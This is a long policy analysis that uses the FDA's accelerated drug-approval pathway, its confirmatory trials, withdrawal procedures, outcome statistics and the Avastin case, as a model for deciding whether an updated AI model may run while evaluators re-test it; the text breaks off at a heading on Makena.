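# Should an Updated AI Model Keep Its Deployment Approval While It Is Being Re-evaluated?

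## The question and how accelerated approval of drugs works

Hospitals, companies and regulators often evaluate an AI model before they let people rely on it, but each evaluation covers only one version. After release, developers retrain their models, adjust their safeguards or replace them with successors, and each change can alter the behaviour that the evaluators measured. Someone then has to decide what may run while the evaluators test the new version. Drug regulators face a related problem. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell certain drugs before they have finished proving that the drugs help patients, on condition that they finish the proof afterwards. Many of these drugs did turn out to help, but some stayed on sale for years after the trial meant to confirm their benefit had failed.

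Take a developer that hosts a model on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet. Version 1 has passed its evaluation and holds an approval. The developer now ships version 2, and the evaluators need 30 days to test it. For those 30 days there are three choices:

- keep version 1 running and hold version 2 back;
- run version 2 provisionally, on condition that the developer sees the testing through;
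- suspend both versions until the results are in.

Keeping version 1 in use seems cautious because the evidence on it is complete, but less so if version 2 fixes a security hole that attackers have begun to exploit. Users would then stay exposed for as long as version 1 runs. Switching to version 2 gives them the fix immediately but also exposes them to any new faults it introduces. Suspending the service avoids both risks but takes it away from people who may depend on it. Suspension makes sense mainly when version 1 has a flaw too serious to tolerate and nobody yet knows whether version 2 fixes it.

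A different problem arises when new doubts emerge about a model that hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher finds, six months after the approval, that users can talk version 1 into giving dangerous medical advice. The evidence behind the approval was incomplete from the start, and there may be no earlier version worth going back to. When version 2 arrives, by contrast, the case for version 1 is as good as before, and the only missing evidence is about version 2. The two problems overlap if version 2 is already running provisionally and does badly on a test, because someone then has to deal with new doubts about a product in daily use.

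### What "approval" means for an AI model

The word covers at least four things, and they differ in who can take the approval away.

Deployment approval can mean a legal conformity assessment. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system, or in some cases an outside body, checks the system against the law's requirements before it goes on the market. Whether an updated model needs a new assessment depends on whether the law treats the change as a "substantial modification", a term whose definition varies between laws.

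It can also mean a buyer's clearance, as when a hospital committee or a bank's risk department reviews a model and lets staff use it. They can stop their staff from using version 2, but they can't control anyone else's use.

Deployment approval often means only that the developer tests its own model, judges the results and decides to release it. The sponsor (the company that seeks or holds an approval) is then also the judge, and an outsider who disagrees has no approval to revoke.

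Finally, some policy proposals would require a government licence before a developer could deploy the most capable models. This would come closest to drug approval, where a public agency grants permission and can withdraw it, and sale without permission is illegal. It is also the only form that is still just a proposal. Lessons from drug law about an agency's powers will apply to the other forms only where a statute or contract provides similar powers.

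### Why accelerated approval is an imperfect match

Accelerated approval lets the US FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign of benefit, with confirmation to follow. It covers new drugs and new uses of existing drugs. Changes to an already approved drug, such as moving production to a new factory, fall under separate rules, which are a closer match for version 2's situation.

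FDA generally reserves accelerated approval for conditions with an unmet medical need, so the patients often have no good alternative. Users of version 1 already have a working product with complete evidence behind it, which weakens the case for moving them quickly to version 2. Confirming a drug's benefit also tends to take years, compared with 30 days in the example. A developer that has kept version 1 on its servers can move every user back to it, whereas a drug company has to recall tablets from pharmacies.

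FDA has a long record of using accelerated approval to grant permission now in exchange for evidence later. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for an institute that assesses the value of drugs, reports that FDA did this 278 times between 1992 and 2021. FDA still uses the route regularly. In September 2026, it granted accelerated approval to sevabertinib for a form of advanced lung cancer (FDA, 2026).

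### The HIV crisis and the 1992 rule

Since the 1960s, American law has required proof that a drug works before it can be sold, and the trials that provide this proof are slow. During the AIDS epidemic, patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish. The FDA first responded with an interim rule for AIDS, some cancers and other life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses (FDA, 1988). It reasoned that physicians and patients will generally accept greater risks from treatments for such illnesses.

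Two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, then served as a trial run. FDA approved them because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer or fell ill less often. The approvals were easier to defend because studies of the clinical benefit, sponsored by a federal research institute, were nearly complete, and both manufacturers had agreed in advance to a quick withdrawal if the benefit did not appear.

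FDA then issued the general rule in December 1992 as *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). In the preamble, the agency answers 54 public comments, and the commenters foresaw much of what later went wrong. One of them proposed the name "conditional approval". FDA refused because, it said, the essence of the scheme was acceleration, not the imposition of conditions. The agency also insisted that these drugs would meet the ordinary legal standard of safety and effectiveness. They would have full marketing approval, insurers could pay for them as for any other drug, and patients would not have to sign a special consent form.

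That claim about the ordinary standard drew the sharpest objection. One commenter wrote that the rule "allows belief rather than evidence" to support a conclusion about a drug's effectiveness. Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act* reported a similar argument from Paul Leber, who ran FDA's neuropharmacology division, that early access to promising drugs differs from early access to safe and effective ones. FDA answered that a sponsor would still have to prove an effect in well-controlled studies. Only the kind of effect would differ, and it would have to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. This answer is sound but incomplete, because if the prediction is wrong, a well-run trial will have proved an effect that doesn't benefit patients.

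### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is what a trial measures to decide whether a drug works. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is an early measure that stands in for a clinical endpoint, usually a laboratory value or an image. For example, doctors can see tumour shrinkage on a scan within months, while a difference in survival may take years and many more patients to detect.

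FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for industry, sorts such measures by the strength of the evidence behind them. Blood pressure can support an ordinary approval because it is validated, meaning that many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Body temperature during an infection cannot serve this purpose, because a drug can bring down a fever without affecting the disease. Accelerated approval is for the measures in between, which are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, such as a rise in haemoglobin of more than one gram per decilitre after 24 weeks of treatment in people with sickle cell disease. It can also be based on an intermediate clinical endpoint, which is a real but early or short-lived benefit that may predict a lasting one.

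"Reasonably likely" is a matter of judgment, and experts have been badly wrong. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which FDA cited in 1992, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as doctors had hoped, but patients who took them were more likely to die. Other treatments made bones denser without preventing fractures. The agency gave two general reasons why such predictions fail. The surrogate may not help cause the outcome, or the drug may do less good and more harm than a small, short trial could reveal. Kaltenboeck and colleagues therefore stress that a surrogate must not only correlate with the clinical outcome, but changes in it must predict how that outcome changes under treatment.

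A surrogate can also become validated as evidence accumulates. In HIV treatment, the FDA at first accepted 24 weeks of reduced virus in the blood as grounds for accelerated approval and 48 weeks as confirmation. The measure is now validated, and a shorter-term effect on it can support ordinary approval.

Regular approvals, not just provisional ones, can rely on a surrogate. Research described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* found that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to further uses based on surrogates. Accelerated approval adds a duty to confirm the drug's benefit afterward. In the AI example, the closest equivalent to a surrogate is a set of automated tests that the developer runs on version 2 on the day of release. The scores are available within hours and stand in for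 how the model will behave with real users over months.

### The confirmatory trial and conversion

The sponsor of a drug with accelerated approval must normally run a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real. The trial must meet the same scientific standards as one for ordinary approval, and the sponsor must pursue it with "due diligence". FDA takes this to mean that the sponsor must commit enough money and staff to get an answer as soon as possible. In the meantime, the label must state that the benefit is uncertain, and the sponsor must send its advertising to the agency before using it.

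If the trial succeeds, FDA releases the sponsor from the requirement, a step known as conversion to traditional approval. If the trial fails, or the sponsor neglects it, FDA may withdraw the approval.

Commenters in 1992 doubted that sponsors would hurry to finish their studies after approval. One warned that a company has little incentive to finish the study once it has approval, especially when early results look bad. The commenter wanted binding timelines, heavy fines and a published list of companies that fell behind. FDA declined to add these sanctions. It expected that the studies would usually be under way by the time of approval and that there would be "reasonable enthusiasm" for settling the open questions. Thirty years later, Congress gave FDA powers so that it would not have to rely on sponsors behaving as it hoped.

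Whatever the sponsor's motives, approval can also make it harder to recruit for the study that is supposed to justify it, because a patient who can get the new drug from a pharmacy has little reason to join a trial that may assign a placebo. Sponsors can get around this by testing the drug at an earlier stage of the same disease, where it is not yet on sale for that use, or by designing a single trial that yields the surrogate result first and the clinical result later. Hosted AI models have an advantage here that drugs do not, because evaluators can test version 2 on their own machines whether or not the public is using it.

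### The 2022 reform

Two events pushed Congress to act. In 2021, FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) on evidence so uncertain that three members of its advisory committee resigned. In 2022, the health department's inspector general reported that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount. Some sponsors had not settled a protocol or enrolled a patient more than a year after approval, according to the law firm Crowell's client note *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"* (2025).

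The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which Congress passed in late 2022 as part of a spending law, made four changes that matter here:

- FDA must set the conditions of the confirmatory study no later than the day of approval. They may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- FDA may require that the study be under way before approval, or within a set time after it.
- Sponsors must report on progress about every 180 days, where they used to report once a year, and FDA must publish what they report.
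- FDA has a new expedited procedure for withdrawing an approval.

The amended text now stands in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The word "may" does a lot of work in it. FDA may require a confirmatory study; if it does not, it has to publish its reasons. It may insist on an early start. How much the reform achieves therefore depends on how the agency uses its discretion, and FDA set out its intentions in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). It generally intends to refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way, and it will count a trial as under way if it passes three tests:

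1. The trial has a target completion date that fits diligent and timely work, given its design and aims.
2. The sponsor's progress so far and its plans give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time.
3. Enrolment has begun.

For the completion date, FDA considers how fast the disease progresses, what other treatments might draw patients away, and how long the outcome takes to appear. In cancer, the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit is about three years, including FDA's review. To help assure timely completion, the sponsor proposes benchmarks, such as the number of patients enrolled or hospitals taking part. The enrolment test generally counts only patients in the phase that can confirm the benefit, not those in a preliminary dosing phase. If FDA expects recruitment to collapse after approval, it may require the trial to be fully enrolled before approval.

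Sponsors still have some room to negotiate over these tests. FDA gives no minimum number or share of patients, as Crowell points out. A sponsor that misses its own benchmarks can offer a justification and a plan to catch up, and the agency will then consider whether approval is still appropriate. FDA also makes exceptions for trials that must wait for an event such as an outbreak, and for some rare diseases. Even so, the agency enforced the policy before writing it down. In March 2024 it turned down Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab over enrolment in the drug's confirmatory trials, as BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* (2025) noted.

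The guidance appears to still be a draft. Its comment period closed in March 2025, and FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026. The broader guidance of December 2024 was also still a draft in April 2026. Neither document binds FDA or the companies, but the underlying statute does.

In the example, before anyone uses version 2, the three tests would require the developer and the evaluators to set an end date for testing it, commit the people and computing power to meet that date, and start testing.

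### How FDA withdraws an accelerated approval

The U.S. Code gives four grounds for expedited withdrawal: the sponsor fails to conduct the required study with due diligence; the study fails to verify the benefit; other evidence shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe or effective"; or the sponsor spreads false or misleading advertising. A failed study is grounds for withdrawal even if it does not prove that the drug is worthless, because the sponsor promised proof of the benefit and has not delivered it.

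None of these grounds ends an approval by itself. The statute contains no automatic lapse, meaning a date on which the permission expires unless someone renews it. An accelerated approval continues until FDA acts, and to act against an unwilling sponsor the agency has to go through a sequence of steps, which FDA described in its 2024 draft:

1. Officials of the FDA centre that approved the drug discuss their concerns with the sponsor. Many cases could end here, with the sponsor asking for withdrawal itself.
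2. If the sponsor resists, the centre generally convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, in public, before it decides whether to propose withdrawal.
3. The centre sends the sponsor a written notice that proposes withdrawal and explains why.
4. The centre publishes the proposal and invites public comment, normally for 30 days. The sponsor generally has the same 30 days to file a written appeal or ask for a meeting with the FDA commissioner. It can also request an advisory committee, unless one has already advised on the matter. A sponsor that lets the deadline pass may lose these rights.
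5. The commissioner, or a delegate who took no part in the proposal, considers the appeal. The sponsor generally cannot bring in evidence that it could have shown to the advisory committee and did not.
6. If the sponsor has asked for a meeting, it takes place after the written exchange, with the centre invited.
7. The commissioner or delegate issues a decision that answers the sponsor's objections and the public comments. It normally takes effect at once.

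The draft leaves less room for argument at the end of the process. If the studies have not verified a benefit, the commissioner generally intends to withdraw approval "in the absence of unusual circumstances", and need not answer a sponsor's plea for leniency in detail. Public comment and the sponsor's response each have a 30-day limit, but there is no deadline for the advisory committee, the meeting or the final decision, or for the centre to begin the process after a trial has failed. By law, all the required steps come before withdrawal, so the drug stays on the market during them.

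In 1992, FDA considered a commenter's suggestion that it take a drug off the market as soon as a ground for withdrawal existed and hold the hearing afterwards. The law already allowed this for an "imminent hazard" to public health, and FDA kept that treatment for real emergencies. It reasoned that a fast procedure would be prompt enough in all other cases and would leave time for debate before patients lost the drug. Other commenters predicted that withdrawal would be politically hard once doctors and patients had grown used to a product. FDA replied that an ineffective drug's acceptance was "not a basis for continued marketing".

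It also told sponsors who thought the procedure gave them too little protection that accelerated approval was optional. A company that chose it agreed to the withdrawal terms as part of the approval process, and one that objected to those terms could take the slower, ordinary route and keep its right to a full formal hearing.

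## Studies of how often confirmatory trials fail, run late or end in withdrawal

Researchers have counted in several ways how often FDA's accelerated approvals go wrong. Most of them study cancer drugs, which received 83% of the accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2021. They usually count indications, which are the individual approved uses of a drug. A drug approved for both bladder cancer and breast cancer has two indications and can lose one while staying on sale for the other.

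### Conversions and withdrawals

Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who worked for the drug company Amgen, give the broadest count in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. They covered all 278 accelerated approvals from the programme's first three decades, for cancer and all other diseases. By the end of 2021, FDA had converted 139 of them to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 had ended in withdrawal, and the other 107 were still unresolved.

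This is the source of the common statement, repeated by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, that half of accelerated approvals convert. The other half didn't all fail, because some had not yet reached an outcome. Of the 171 approvals that had, 81% were converted and 19% were withdrawn.

The withdrawal rate is a little higher for cancer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed the 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had converted to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were undecided. A related study, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, counts one more withdrawal and reports that 23% of decided cases ended in withdrawal.

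Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used a cleaner design, looking at 46 cancer indications approved between 2013 and 2017 so that each had more than five years to reach an outcome. Of these, 63% had converted to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were still open. Withdrawals made up about a quarter of the decided cases.

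Withdrawal rates only approximate failure rates. Sponsors sometimes give up an indication because they can't recruit enough patients, or because a better treatment has made the trial pointless. Some approvals also stay in place after the confirmatory trial fails, and FDA's cancer officials call these "dangling". Beakes-Read and colleagues found five dangling approvals at the end of 2021, but sponsors had just given up a batch of others under pressure from FDA. We can't infer from that count how many approvals had dangled at some point in the previous 30 years.

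These rates can't be applied to AI updates. They describe new drugs for serious diseases that companies chose and FDA screened, and an updated model may be much more or much less likely to fail its re-evaluation.

### Are outcomes arriving faster?

The FDA and sponsors appear to have become much quicker at converting cancer indications to full approval or withdrawing them. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer indications from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to conversion fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years.

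Part of this improvement is probably an artefact of when the researchers stopped counting, because slow withdrawals of recent approvals had not happened yet. A data set that ends in 2024 would include a 2020 approval withdrawn after two years, but would miss the withdrawal of a 2020 approval that a sponsor gives up in 2030. No approval granted after the middle of 2015 could have shown a delay of 9.5 years by the end of 2024.

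The same problem is easy to see in the figures from Beakes-Read and colleagues, who grouped approvals by the decade in which FDA granted them:

| Approvals granted in | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending | Median years to conversion | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

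Nearly every case from the first two decades is closed, so those medians will barely change. In the third decade, 102 of 167 approvals were still pending, and each one that ends late will raise a median. Beakes-Read and colleagues note that the figure for conversions will change, but they call the drop in withdrawal time "a significant improvement" without the same warning. A standard remedy is to include pending approvals in the calculation as cases that have lasted at least as long as observed so far. Neither Beakes-Read and colleagues nor Tibau and colleagues did this for their medians.

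Still, I would not dismiss the whole improvement, and the table itself gives a reason.

Early withdrawals have become more common. Of the six withdrawals from the 1990s group, at most three, or 6% of the group's approvals, came within ten years of approval. In the newest group, sponsors or FDA had already ended 14 approvals, or 8%, although most approvals in the group were far less than ten years old.

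The count of cancer withdrawals also supports this. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report six between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The increase began before Congress strengthened FDA's powers in late 2022. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) counts 15 cancer withdrawals by mid-2022, so at least nine of the 25 must predate the new law. In April 2021, FDA brought six dangling cancer approvals before its advisory committee in public. Beakes-Read and colleagues report that sponsors gave up four dangling approvals between that meeting and the end of the year, though not necessarily all from among those six. Public scrutiny may therefore have had some effect even under the old rules.

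The trend in time to conversion is less certain. Liu and colleagues, whose data start in 2013, found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while Jenei and colleagues reported that it fell. The two studies cover different years, and the start and end dates of each could partly explain the trend it found. It would be unwise to base a policy on the claim that confirmation now takes about two years.

### How many trials run late

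A confirmatory trial can meet its deadline and still be slow, because FDA may have allowed the sponsor a long time. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, compared trials with the deadlines that FDA and the sponsors had agreed. They found 177 trial requirements attached to 140 indications approved between January 2012 and July 2021. The median time allowed was 3.5 years, but deadlines ranged from about a month to 14 years after approval.

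By September 2021, 100 of the 177 requirements were complete or due, and 54 of those 100 were late. The late group breaks down as follows:

- Sponsors had fulfilled 27, a median of one year after the deadline.
- Sponsors had withdrawn the indication in three cases, a median of 1.4 years after the deadline.
- The other 24 were still incomplete, and already a median of 1.8 years overdue.

Cancer trials were late less often than trials for other diseases (39 of 84, compared with 15 of 16). Thirteen of those 15 late trials were for blood disorders, so the second figure is weak evidence about fields such as neurology, where only one trial had come due.

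The 54% may be too low because the 100 trials include those that finished ahead of their deadlines but leave out unfinished trials whose deadlines had not yet passed, even if they were badly behind. Sponsors had already told FDA that 14 of these unfinished trials were delayed.

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported a lower figure, 35 of 104, in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The figure is lower because the report leaves out trials that finished late, which Deshmukh and colleagues included, and counts trials that were not yet due. Craven (2022) noted in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* that four of the applications were more than five years overdue.

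Amgen's researchers described much the same backlog more favorably. They set aside the 77 pending approvals less than 3.2 years old and classed 22 of the remaining 30 as on time. Ten of those were on time by their original milestones, and the other 12 only by revised ones that FDA had agreed to after the original dates slipped. Some delays had good reasons. The pandemic disrupted three trials, and in four cancer trials patients' disease progressed more slowly than expected, so collecting enough data took longer. But FDA does not routinely publish the revised dates, so outsiders cannot check whether a trial is late by the current schedule.

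*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) covers cancer drugs approved on trials with no comparison group. It found that 18 of the 67 US drugs still awaiting confirmation (27%) had passed their deadline. This is lower than the inspector general's 34%, but the samples differ too much to show that the 2022 reform caused the difference.

### What went with faster conversion

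Tibau and colleagues also asked what distinguished the quick conversions from the slow ones. Among the 102 cancer indications that converted, four features known at the time of approval went with a shorter wait:

| Feature at approval | Median years to conversion with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial already under way | 2.78 | 5.59 |
| Priority review, FDA's six-month review for drugs that promise a marked improvement | 2.90 | 5.11 |
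| No boxed warning, the most serious safety warning on a US label | 2.90 | 4.61 |
| At least intermediate benefit in the first trial | 2.37 | 3.81 |

The researchers measured benefit on a scale from the European Society for Medical Oncology, which combines treatment results, side effects and quality of life. Several features made no clear difference, including whether the first trial was randomized and how many trials supported the approval.

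The gap is largest for trials already under way, which supports FDA's current policy of insisting on an early start. The gap remained when Tibau and colleagues added the withdrawn indications, at 2.98 versus 5.98 years. So early trials seem to produce unfavorable results sooner, as well as favorable ones.

Some of this gap arises because time is counted from approval, so a three-year trial that began a year earlier has only two years left to run. That part of the benefit should appear whenever a regulator requires an early start. The rest may arise because sponsors with a trial running by the day of approval have more money, better staff or a more promising drug, none of which an unprepared sponsor would gain by being forced to start early. Tibau and colleagues compared one feature at a time, without adjusting for the others, so their results don't show how much of the 2.8-year gap an early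 start would close by itself. Only 21 of the 102 trials began after approval, and these may have tested the weaker or older drugs.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. If evaluators need 30 days and start 10 days before release, users spend at most 20 days on an untested version, provided the version released is the one being tested.

More worryingly, confirmatory results tended to take longest for drugs with a serious safety warning or a weak early result, where patients most needed an answer. Tibau and colleagues conclude that a long delay should itself make doctors and patients cautious.

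### What conversion does and does not prove

A drug can be converted without proof that it lengthens life. In the same study, only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials found a significant improvement in survival. Thirty-five reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions were based on surrogate measures, so one surrogate had in effect been used to confirm another.

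However, a drug may lengthen survival even if its trial fails to show it. In many cancer trials, patients in the control group may switch to the new drug once their disease worsens. This is often humane, but it shrinks any difference in survival because both groups then take the drug. Sponsors also often run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of disease, who live longer anyway, so the trial may be too small or too short to detect a gain. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give these reasons for FDA's willingness to convert such drugs. They also describe drugs that delayed tumour growth but shortened lives, usually because the early effect was small or the drug was very toxic.

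So the conversion rate of roughly three in four decided cancer cases is an upper bound on how often early promise led to better survival or quality of life, the outcomes that matter most to patients. Liu and colleagues found such a benefit in 43% of their 46 indications and no such benefit in 41%. The rest had no results.

### What doctors prescribed in the meantime

Time on the market matters less if nobody uses the drug. Two research letters in the journal *JAMA Oncology* looked at what doctors did.

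Parikh and colleagues used health records from US cancer clinics for 4,342 patients with one of five cancers. For each cancer, FDA had granted an accelerated approval that was later withdrawn after a negative trial. While those approvals stood, 26.1% of eligible treatment starts used the drug in question. This figure is a share of treatments rather than patients, and it covers only indications chosen because they failed, so it does not show how many cancer patients overall received a failed drug.

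Use dropped considerably after the negative trial was published, from a share of 35.5% between approval and publication to 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. The drop varied by cancer. In stomach cancer, the share fell from 71% to 39%, and the approval stood for three years after publication. In small cell lung cancer, the withdrawal came four months before the trial appeared in print, so the 2.5% given for the later interval is hard to interpret.

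The second letter, by Catherine Hwang and colleagues, followed four drug uses in the insurance records of 762,752 patients. Craven (2025) reported in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that negative trial results came 12 to 113 months after approval, and formal withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months. For one breast cancer use, monthly prescribing rose by 16 patients per million before the result and fell by 28 per million after it. *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the fall followed publication of the trial, not the withdrawal.

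Doctors may have read the trials, or insurers may have stopped paying, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. All the patients had commercial insurance, and other events at the time could have affected prescribing. Some continued use may also have been sensible, since one lymphoma drug had failed in a mixed group of patients but seemed to help those with certain subtypes.

Even with these caveats, both letters suggest that publishing a bad result protects many patients before the regulator acts. That protection depends on doctors being able to choose what they prescribe. Users of a hosted AI model often get whichever version the developer serves, so publishing a failed test of version 2 would help them only if they could return to version 1 or switch to another model.

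### How many years of life early access has added

The best-known estimate of the programme's benefit is 263,000 life-years, a life-year being one additional year lived by one patient. Ágnes Benedict and colleagues at the research firm Evidera produced it in 2024, with funding from a drug company, as Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* states. They built it up in four steps:

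1. They took 69 cancer treatments with accelerated approval for which survival data existed, including some that sponsors later withdrew.
2. From trial results, they modelled how long patients would live on the new drug and on the standard treatment.
3. They estimated how many patients took each drug between accelerated and full approval, using data on actual uptake.
4. They multiplied the difference in survival by the number of patients and added up the results for 2006 to 2022.

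The total covers about 911,000 patients, an average of three and a half months each. Under other assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years. Patterson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, defend this approach on behalf of the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed research group. They object to studies such as that of Liu and colleagues, which sort drugs by whether they have a proven benefit, because counting drugs gives a rarely used drug that failed the same weight as a successful one that reached thousands of people. The objection is fair, and it is the strongest argument for the programme.

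Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, criticise the 263,000 figure because the model behind it left out 47% of eligible indications, drew patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and mixed randomized trials with weaker studies. They estimated a gain of 76,164 life-years among 178,708 patients who received drugs early through Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Their estimate covers 90 cancer indications approved between 2012 and 2020.

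That total is much smaller but covers far fewer patients. It comes to about five months per patient, more than in the industry-funded model. Critics and defenders therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest about whether early access has lengthened lives on average.

The life-years gained in the Medicare study were very unevenly distributed. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of them. Forty-one of the 90 indications produced none, and four appear to have shortened patients' lives. The 31,245 patients who received breast cancer drugs gained 1,648 life-years in total, or about 19 days each. About 17% of all patients took a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn, and the yearly share had reached 26% by 2020.

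Naci and colleagues point out that this is made worse because poor drugs stay in early access longer than very good ones, so more patients take them. A very good drug tends to pass its confirmatory trial quickly, which ends early access while few patients have used it. Among the breast cancer indications, those with a survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to reach an outcome, and those without one took 36.4 months.

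Their estimate could be too high or too low. They counted any numerical advantage in survival, even one that might have been due to chance, but assumed no gain where survival data were missing. They also left out quality of life and harm from side effects.

A third estimate, from a study led by the drug company Genentech, relies on patient records. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients who took one of 23 newly approved treatments with similar patients on standard care, many of whom had been treated up to five years earlier. Patients on 15 of the 23 treatments lived significantly longer. The estimated national gain was 50,848 life-years for 118,107 patients, again about five months each.

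The advantage of this method is that it covers ordinary patients during the period of early access. Its weakness is that cancer care improves over time, so later patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the drug. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records. Three of the four withdrawn indications in the sample also showed a significant benefit, in survival or in the time before the disease worsened, so either the confirmatory trials missed a real benefit or the comparison shows benefits too easily.

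All three estimates of the gain from accelerated approval assume that patients would otherwise have waited the full time between that approval and the final decision. Without early sales, sponsors might have finished their trials sooner, and patients who could not get the drug elsewhere would have had more reason to enrol. The wait would then have been shorter, and the gain from accelerated approval smaller.

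## Case histories of drugs that stayed on sale after a failed trial

Most sponsors give up an accelerated approval once FDA asks them to. Three refused, so FDA had to complete the full withdrawal procedure for Avastin (breast cancer), Makena (preventing premature birth), and Pepaxto (a blood cancer). FDA published enough about each case to work out what took up the months between a bad trial result and the end of the approval.

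There was at least one more appeal against a proposed withdrawal, although Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only these. In August 2010, FDA proposed to withdraw midodrine, which it had approved in 1996 for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, and received a request for a hearing. Fifteen months later, FDA still appeared to be delaying the hearing, according to Karst's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (2011). It had instead opened a public discussion of the trials needed to show whether the drug helps.

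Cases like these can't show how long a typical withdrawal takes. They are on record because the sponsors fought, and sponsors that agree quickly leave little to study. All three drugs were also eventually withdrawn, which makes the delay look wasted in hindsight, but it would look justified for a drug that failed one trial and later proved beneficial.

### Avastin

Genentech's Avastin (bevacizumab) slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. It was already on sale for other cancers in February 2008, when FDA granted it accelerated approval for use with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel in advanced breast cancer. The evidence came from E2100, a trial of 722 women. Avastin held back the cancer for a median of 5.5 extra months but did not clearly lengthen life, and FDA's advisory committee had voted 5 to 4 against approval.

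Two confirmatory trials were already running, and Genentech sent FDA the results in November 2009. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reports that Avastin delayed the cancer's progress by 0.9 months in AVADO, which enrolled 736 women. RIBBON-1 enrolled 1,237 women in two groups on different chemotherapies, and the delay was 1.2 months in one group and 2.9 months in the other. Neither trial showed longer survival.

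The confirmatory trials of Avastin found small but statistically significant delays in the cancer's progress, so Kaltenboeck and colleagues go too far in writing that the trials found no delay. Pazdur (2010), FDA's head of cancer drugs, acknowledged that the delays were statistically significant but objected to their size in the memo that recommended withdrawal, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. FDA had approved the drug because a delay of 5.5 months seemed large, and Genentech was supposed to show either a similar delay or longer survival.

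Pazdur also suspected that the 5.5 months had been partly luck. The researchers had stopped E2100 early, after 65% of the planned events, which made the estimate more likely to be off. A later trial of the same drug combination supports his suspicion. According to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*, women in that trial went a median of 11.0 months without progression if they took Avastin and 8.8 months if they didn't, a difference of 2.2 months.

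The advisory committee reviewed the confirmatory results in July 2010 and voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal. FDA formally proposed withdrawal on 16 December 2010 and held a hearing on 28 and 29 June 2011, where the committee again voted for it, 6 to 0. The commissioner withdrew the approval on 18 November 2011, two years after the results arrived.

About 17,000 women with breast cancer were taking Avastin when FDA made its proposal. In the pooled trials, 37% of women who took it with chemotherapy had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. If those rates held outside the trials, roughly 2,400 of the 17,000 would have avoided a side effect this serious by taking chemotherapy alone.

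Many doctors cut back on prescribing the drug before the commissioner's decision. Vitry and colleagues cite a study of 122 US cancer practices in which use for breast cancer fell by 37% between May and November 2010, and had fallen by 63% just before the withdrawal.

### Makena

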